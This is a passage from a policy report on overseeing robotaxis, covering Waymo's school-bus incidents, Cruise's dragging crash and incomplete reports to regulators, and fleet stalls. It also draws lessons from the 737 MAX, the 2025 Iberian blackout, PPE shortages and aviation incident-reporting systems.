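To settle the question, NHTSA needs to know how often the taxis met a stopped school bus and how often they failed to wait. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, video of each incident, and an account of what remote assistants did. As of the November query, more than 13 months after the first known case, the public had neither figure. NHTSA had not established why the later incidents happened or whether the fix was inadequate.

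### What Cruise told its regulators

The school bus inquiry began late because the regulator lacked information. In an earlier case, a company met its regulators within a day of a crash but failed to explain the most important part of what its car did.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

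Cruise said in its recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side impact, but here it seriously harmed a person who was under the car. An STPA team examining the "pull over" command would have had to ask when the car should not pull over, and a fairly obvious answer is when someone is under it. Cruise estimated that a similar crash could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so test driving alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

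Cruise had video of the dragging within hours. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before staff met officials on 3 October. Those staff did not describe it in the meetings. They planned to rely on the video to show it, but a poor internet connection sometimes interrupted playback. California's motor vehicle department said it had not seen the dragging and had learned of it from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video. The company's initial written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

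Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. But in a later settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and the company stopped all driverless operations two days later. It recalled 950 cars in early November to change how they respond after a collision. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California's public utilities regulator. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

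The state used its power over permits quickly once officials knew what had happened. The fines were small for a company of this size, so the threat of losing permits probably gave competitors a stronger reason to be candid. That threat may also tempt a company to say as little as possible about a bad crash, which is a good reason for regulators to obtain the complete recording themselves.

### Blocked ambulances and stalled fleets

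A driverless car that stops when its software can't handle a situation may look safe in its own records. If it stops in front of a fire station, it could harm a patient two miles away by delaying the crew, without the car recording the harm or the developer knowing about it. Comparing many incidents across a city reveals these harms.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and that the agency planned to meet developers to discuss solutions. In the letter, he named no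 company and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

Emergency crews had noticed the problem by June 2023, three years before the federal letter. That month, a Cruise car stopped in the street a block from the scene of a mass shooting in San Francisco, and crews used the next lane to get around it. Streetsblog California's *Advocates Call on Congress to Put the Brakes on Reckless Autonomous Vehicle Rollouts* (2023) quoted the head of the police officers' union, who said that the city's fire department had already had many encounters with such cars. The delay may be partly because fleets were much smaller in 2023, but there was also no national system to collect the evidence that police and fire departments held.

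Developers could have anticipated that stopped cars would delay emergency services. If a hazard analysis lists such delays as a loss, engineers have to ask where a stopped car would endanger people elsewhere. One meeting with the fire department could have been enough to identify this loss. Predicting how often thousands of cars would cause these delays is harder, so cities would still need to count them.

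A fleet can also stop all at once. *Wired* reported in 2022 that nearly 60 Cruise cars had stalled in San Francisco over 90 minutes one night in June, after losing contact with a company server. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in the city left some Waymo taxis waiting for remote assistants. The taxis could treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant. According to Waymo, its taxis got through more than 7,000 unlit signals that day.

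A calculation with invented figures shows how a cautious rule for one car can overload a fleet's assistants. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On a normal day, 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, which makes 50 requests a minute. Then the traffic lights fail, and 800 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes and ask for help at half of those junctions. That adds 200 requests a minute, for a total of 250, so at first the queue grows by 110 requests a minute.

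A test of one taxi at one dark junction would have found no problem. A fleet simulation could have exposed the weakness if its engineers had included a power cut, which makes hundreds of cars send requests for help at the same time. Waymo said within days that it was giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. It responded quickly because the failure was obvious to anyone in the street. Cruise's stoppage three years earlier had a different cause, but it had already shown that a single problem could immobilise many cars.

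### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA's main source of routine information about automated driving is a 2021 order that requires companies to report crashes. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The order has made public much that companies might otherwise have kept private, but it covers only crashes.

| Event | Did it require a federal crash report? | How did officials learn about it? |
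|---|---|---|
| A Waymo taxi passed a school bus in Atlanta | No | NHTSA saw a media report |
| A Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian | Yes | Cruise reported the crash but initially omitted the dragging |
| A Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica | Yes | Waymo's report led NHTSA to open an inquiry |
| A Cruise taxi stopped near a mass shooting | No | Emergency crews had to get around it |
| Waymo taxis stalled in a power cut | No, unless one hit something | The stalled taxis were visible in the street |

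Once NHTSA opens an inquiry, it can request almost any information. In its letter to Waymo, the agency requested video starting at least 30 seconds before each suspected violation and warned of penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer. But the agency first has to learn of a possible problem. In the school bus case, it relied on a news report, while the company was already studying a rising trend.

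Another weakness is that the company involved writes the report, so an incomplete account can go unnoticed unless someone has independent evidence, as the Cruise case showed. The reports also don't include mileage.

Burton and McDermid suggest that regulators collect selected fleet-wide indicators, such as how often people intervene, how often the software changes and how often the developer has to revise its safety case. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed collecting reports of immobilised vehicles, system failures and hard braking as well as crashes. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quotes a call for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing.

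More reporting has drawbacks. Interventions and requests for help are harder to define than crashes and easier to hide. Two companies may define an intervention differently, and the one that looks more carefully for problems will report more of them. A company judged on how often its cars ask for help could also make them ask less often, even when asking would be safer.

Regulators could reduce these problems by choosing a few events and requiring companies to report how often each one happened and how often it could have happened. For school buses, a company would report how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed while the signals were on. Officials could check a sample against the buses' cameras, and check reports of blocked emergency vehicles against fire department logs. Smaller towns may have neither the cameras nor the staff to do this, so their children's safety would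 depend on larger cities finding problems with the cars.

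## Which lessons apply to complex systems that are not autonomous?

A regulator can direct questions about a robotaxi to the one company that designed the car, keeps its records and can change its software. Many complex human-operated systems have no single company that fills all these roles. The three cases here are an airliner from one manufacturer, an electricity grid with many owners, and a supply network that nobody designed.

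### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was automated but not autonomous, because two pilots flew it while software moved some of its controls. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and positioned differently, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose appeared to point too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down.

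The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could bring it back up, but MCAS would push again a few seconds later. This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within 13 minutes of take-off, killing 346 people.

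McDermid and colleagues summarise the early findings of a US congressional investigation. Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with any malfunction of MCAS, although most of them didn't know it existed. The company knew that a pilot who took more than 10 seconds to diagnose the problem and respond risked catastrophe, but it kept this from the regulator, the airlines and the pilots. A warning that the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet. Partly because it assumed pilots would cope, Boeing did not class MCAS as safety-critical, so the software received less scrutiny.

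The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also delegated part of that scrutiny to Boeing. Some Boeing employees act as "authorised representatives", who check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. Delegation gives the FAA access to people who know the design well, but they work for the company they are checking. The investigators documented several cases in which these employees failed to represent the FAA's interests, and others in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. The Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the agency's oversight "grossly insufficient" in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

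### Would an ordinary fault analysis have caught it?

McDermid and colleagues class the crashes as a systemic failure, which a broken sensor can trigger but not fully explain. They think analysts who knew only the parts and how each could fail might not have predicted the failure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes a similar view of accidents in general.

Yet an ordinary fault tree would have exposed the weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flying hours, and that pilots fail to recover 1 time in 100. This fault alone would cause a crash every 10 million hours, which is 100 times more often than civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic event per billion hours. To meet the limit, pilots could fail no more than 1 time in 10,000.

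If MCAS compared both sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, it would wrongly activate only if both gave similar false readings in the same hour. That would happen once in 10 billion hours if the sensors failed independently, which meets the limit without help from the pilots.

Boeing's engineers could do this calculation. One of them asked colleagues in a December 2015 email, which Congress later made public, whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The mistake was in the assumed chance that pilots would recover. An analyst who assumes that they nearly always will is going to treat a false activation as a manageable nuisance, and a single sensor will seem adequate. Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee's final report on "multiple missed opportunities" to make the design safer, and mentions faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond.

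The hazard was therefore predictable. The York account is more useful for explaining why nobody corrected the assumption. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus, pilots couldn't object to software they didn't know existed, and the regulator relied on Boeing's staff. A regulator who learned only that complex systems behave unpredictably would miss the simplest remedy, which was to use the second sensor, as MCAS has done since it returned to service in late 2020.

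### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The outage affected more than 50 million people, some for up to 16 hours. A blackout can kill indirectly, for example when it stops medical equipment at home or when people run generators indoors.

The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it that day, but they were set to disconnect if the voltage rose too far, so each disconnection raised the voltage for those that remained.

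This timeline combines *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice, and operators calm them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage |
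| From 12:32:00 | Voltage climbs while large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
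| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The first and last large disconnections were 27 seconds apart. No operator could have diagnosed the problem and acted in that time, so the outcome depended on equipment and settings that organisations had chosen earlier.

Spain's rules let the main network reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with an upper limit of 420 elsewhere in Europe. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the margin was 5 kilovolts at most and sometimes zero. Some plants disconnected even earlier than the rules allowed. Many renewable plants also kept their reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, as the rules then permitted. For example, a hypothetical solar plant that absorbs 20 units at full output would absorb only 10 at half output,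 even if rising voltage meant the grid needed it to absorb more.

The operators had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power and could have helped. But staff had to switch them on by hand, and only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations had made the voltage too low. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and the operators could neither see nor control most of them.

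Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, called the blackout a "perfect storm of multiple factors", Euronews (2026) reported. The blackout did have many causes, but the phrase makes it sound like bad luck, when several of the weaknesses were permanent features of the grid. The panel also found that a 2024 incident in south-east Europe had very similar causes. In the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. More heavy spinning machinery, which some critics of renewable energy favour, would not have kept the grid synchronised with Europe's.

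The panel did not assign blame, but the large utilities blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and accused it of ignoring earlier warnings about voltage, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The utilities have an interest in blaming Red Eléctrica, because Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has opened cases against them as well as against the operator. Ara's *Competition opens new files for infractions similar to those of the blackout* reported that the regulator insists these alleged breaches do not in themselves establish who caused the blackout. The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

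### The shortage of protective equipment in early 2020

In the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, hospitals in Britain and the United States ran short of masks, gowns and other protective equipment. McDermid and colleagues reconstruct the shortage from a few media reports and do not claim that their account is complete.

Some authorities had let their stockpiles run down, and British planners had not properly addressed the care sector. When hospitals used emergency contracts, some foreign suppliers put their own countries first or faced export restrictions from their governments. American officials first rejected masks made to a Chinese standard similar to their own, then accepted them. One senior clinician inspected a shipment in person and took steps to stop federal officials from seizing it. Staff reused equipment and worked at greater risk of infection.

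People also took on tasks that no plan had assigned them. Universities donated equipment, companies converted factories, and volunteers who couldn't do their normal jobs sewed scrubs for hospitals.

A hospital network could fail even if every hospital had a sensible plan. Suppose 20 hospitals each use 10,000 masks a week, and all have an emergency contract with the same supplier, which can make 50,000 extra masks a week. If an outbreak raises one hospital's use fivefold, it needs 40,000 extra masks, which the supplier can provide. If all 20 have outbreaks at once, they need 800,000 extra masks, and the supplier can provide only about 6 per cent of them. An inspector who checked each hospital separately would have approved all 20 plans.

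### Controls before and during operation

McDermid and colleagues distinguish design-time controls, which people apply before a system enters use, from operation-time controls, which they apply while it runs. Hazard analysis, spare sensors and independent review are design-time controls. Monitoring, staff training, emergency rehearsals and incident investigations are mostly operation-time controls. Boeing could have corrected MCAS at design time. A power grid needs both kinds, because engineers design its lines and power stations but its mix of owners and equipment keeps changing.

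McDermid and colleagues consider operation-time controls the only option for ad hoc systems, which form as separate parts become dependent on one another. Nobody designed the mask network, for example, so there was no design to analyse and no authority had a chance to refuse permission. People already depend on such a system by the time anyone notices it exists.

The diagram of the mask shortage nevertheless lists stockpiles and emergency contracts as design-time controls. Both positions make sense if they apply to different things. A health service can design its own stockpile in advance, but not the worldwide network that every other country will be trying to use to refill its own.

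Someone must be responsible for managing the system while it runs. McDermid and colleagues call the person or role responsible for a risk the "duty holder", and think it reasonable to expect the duty holder to have the authority to act. For the supply of protective equipment, a health ministry is probably the best candidate within one country. It can require hospitals and care homes to report their stocks, move supplies between them, and approve foreign standards. But it can't overrule another government's export ban, so countries need to agree in advance how to share scarce supplies.

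A duty holder also has to discover that a new ad hoc system has formed, and the York study leaves open how. In 2024, Britain's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, which could look for such dependencies. The body would mainly advise governments and assess their plans, so ministers would still have to act on its findings.

### Six practices from automated vehicles

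The table gives a judgement of what six practices used for automated vehicles could have changed in each case.

| Practice | 737 MAX | Iberian grid | Protective equipment | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated operating context | Boeing writes down how quickly pilots must react, and airlines can test whether they do | Regulators see that normal voltage can reach the level at which plants may disconnect | Planners list care homes as users and open borders as an assumption | Somebody can describe the whole system |
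| Plan for leaving that context | MCAS switches off and alerts the pilots when the sensors disagree | Automatic equipment acts on high voltage | Stocks last until new factories can deliver | There is a safer state, and time to reach it |
| Safety case with counter-arguments | A reviewer asks what happens if the one sensor is wrong | A reviewer asks what happens if voltage rises faster than staff can respond | A reviewer asks what happens if every hospital orders at once | The author has the evidence, and the reader can refuse approval |
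| Leading indicators | Engineers learn of false readings on earlier flights | Operators track fast voltage changes and unexplained disconnections | Officials count the days of stock left at the emergency rate of use | Owners collect comparable data and share them |
| Staged expansion | Probably little, since a small fleet might not have met the fault sooner | New solar plants wait until the area has enough voltage control | Almost nothing, since nobody launched the network | Somebody can hold back the next stage |
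| Named responsible body | Nothing by itself, since Boeing and the FAA already had clear duties | Red Eléctrica checks the settings of plants it doesn't own | One body counts and allocates the stock | The body has enough power, information and independence |

Most of these practices are easy to apply to the 737 MAX, which, like a robotaxi, has one developer and a regulator that approves the design. They are hardest to apply to the mask network, because even a description of it would have been out of date within days.

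A plan for abnormal conditions is the most widely used of the six, and all three systems already had one. Boeing relied on pilots, the grid on automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers, and hospitals on emergency contracts. Each plan failed because the emergency differed from the one its designers had in mind. A false sensor reading on the MAX set off several alarms at once, which made it harder for pilots to recognise what MCAS was doing. The load shedding worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers doesn't correct excess voltage and can raise it further. A reviewer should therefore ask which emergencies would also disable the plan.

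### What organisations have tried

Air traffic control provides the best example of a fallback that worked. In December 2014, a software failure disabled much of Britain's air traffic management. Controllers kept aircraft safe by handling less traffic, as a robotaxi might slow down after losing a sensor. McDermid and colleagues attribute the quick recovery partly to the experienced controllers and technical experts on site, and to the contractor's engineers, who joined from the United States during their normal working day. Staffing rules and rehearsed procedures made some of this possible, but the failure also happened at a convenient time of day.

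Smart motorways show what can happen when an organisation uses a system outside the operating context it tested. On these English roads, drivers may use the hard shoulder as a traffic lane. In a trial on the M42, the operator provided emergency refuges every 500 metres and lowered the speed limit in that lane, and injury accidents fell by half. During the wider roll-out, the authorities allowed refuges 1.6 km apart and the usual limit of 70 mph, and did not consistently install equipment to detect stopped vehicles. At 70 mph, a driver with a failing engine takes 16 seconds to travel 500 metres to a refuge, but 51 seconds to travel 1.6 km. McDermid and colleagues report a significant increase in accidents on the altered stretches. They had limited information about the causes, but the trial could not have shown that these roads were safe.

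In a staged expansion, a successful first stage is evidence for the second only if the important conditions remain the same. The Boeing 737 had a related problem over decades. Regulators first certified the aircraft in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Reviewers who concentrate on the changes since the last version can approve each modest step without assessing the cumulative change.

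Several organisations had early warning signs before these failures but didn't act on them in time. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same malfunction and recovered by switching off the electric controls for the tailplane. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report omitted this, so neither the mechanics nor the next pilots knew. After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction, about 15 more fatal accidents could occur over the life of the fleet. The agency relied on new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and the second aircraft crashed within five months of the first.

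In Spain, the CNMC found signs that some breaches of grid rules had lasted for "prolonged periods of time", according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). The expert panel now wants indicators that warn of a weakened grid, and a routine check whenever a generator disconnects unexpectedly. These checks resemble studying a robotaxi's near misses. They depend on data that investigators had trouble obtaining even after a national blackout. Investigators received the data on time in Portugal and France, but several Spanish distributors and generating companies caused significant difficulties, Modern Power Systems reported.

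For grids, much of this is still a proposal. The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and its mandate does not include monitoring whether anyone follows them. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reported that the CNMC described the restoration of power as "swift and effective" but found that nobody had fully tested the process beforehand and that some of the power stations in the plan were unavailable on the day. The panel recommends realistic restart tests at least every three years. According to El Español's *Bruselas expedienta a España por carecer de un plan de preparación* (2026), the European Commission opened a case against Spain in October 2026 because the government had not submitted its plan for electricity emergencies, due that January.

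There is even less evidence about safety cases for whole grids or supply networks. The York framework is a first version that its developers call neither complete nor validated, and SCSWG's through-life guidance applies to engineered systems. Britain's pandemic inquiry recommended that outsiders challenge official plans, which would provide the counter-arguments without a full safety case. This is probably a better starting point for an ad hoc system, because a critic can find one false assumption without describing the entire network.

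### What depends on having a fleet

Developers of automated vehicles can learn quickly from thousands of similar cars, but there is only one Iberian grid. ENTSO-E called its 2025 blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years. The rule of three used for crash rates implies that an operator would need 60 years without such a blackout to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they happen less often than once in 20 years. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis accumulates 60 years of service in about a week. Grid operators therefore have to rely on simulations, tests of individual plants and investigations of small disturbances, and the simulations need accurate information from every large owner.

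A robotaxi developer can also correct a fault across its whole fleet with a software update. Waymo took 12 days in November 2025 to install its school bus fix on every vehicle. The 737 MAX had one manufacturer too, but American airlines couldn't fly passengers in it for about 20 months while Boeing changed the software, regulators reviewed it and pilots retrained. Spain's grid has no equivalent of a fleet-wide update because thousands of owners control its equipment, and software could not have corrected the mask shortage.

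If a manufacturer of grid equipment can update its devices remotely, one faulty update could disconnect all of them, so regulators would need to oversee its software much as they would a robotaxi developer's. In 2015, Enphase remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 small solar inverters in Hawaii so that they would stay connected during grid disturbances. The work took about a day because Enphase had made all the inverters and could reach them over the internet.

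### What automated vehicles can learn from aviation

Aviation's incident reporting system began after an avoidable crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach chart and descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

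NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA chose NASA to run the system because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though accidents and crimes don't qualify.

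A similar system would suit people who work with automated vehicles. A remote assistant could report that a yes-or-no question about a school bus was confusing, and a test driver could admit to having dozed off. Their companies might otherwise learn of these problems only after a crash. Other developers could then check for the same weakness. This matters because the developers compete and have little reason to publish their mistakes. The cars' logs would still be necessary because the software can't detect and report everything it misinterprets.

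Aviation authorities also require airlines to have safety management systems, with named managers responsible for them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to extend this requirement to aircraft manufacturers, and the agency did so in 2024. The new UN rules for automated driving also call for such systems, but the rules are too new to show whether the systems prevent crashes on the road. Even in aviation, their effect is hard to isolate because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved during the same decades.

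The blackout investigation offers another practice worth copying. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that ENTSO-E chose experts from two unaffected grid operators to lead its panel and left liability to national authorities. The panel recommends that companies be able to deliver standard data within 24 hours of a major event, without first negotiating legal terms. If California had received Cruise's full recording in this way, officials would not have depended on a video call to learn that the taxi had dragged a woman along the road.

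Reports prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after a controller told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system signalled them to climb. Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to address the conflict, but it had not made clear which instruction crews should follow by July 2002, when a Russian airliner's crew received the same contradictory instructions over Überlingen in Germany. They followed the controller and collided with a cargo aircraft, killing all 71 people on both planes. An agency that collects reports about automated vehicles should therefore have a deadline for answering each serious warning.
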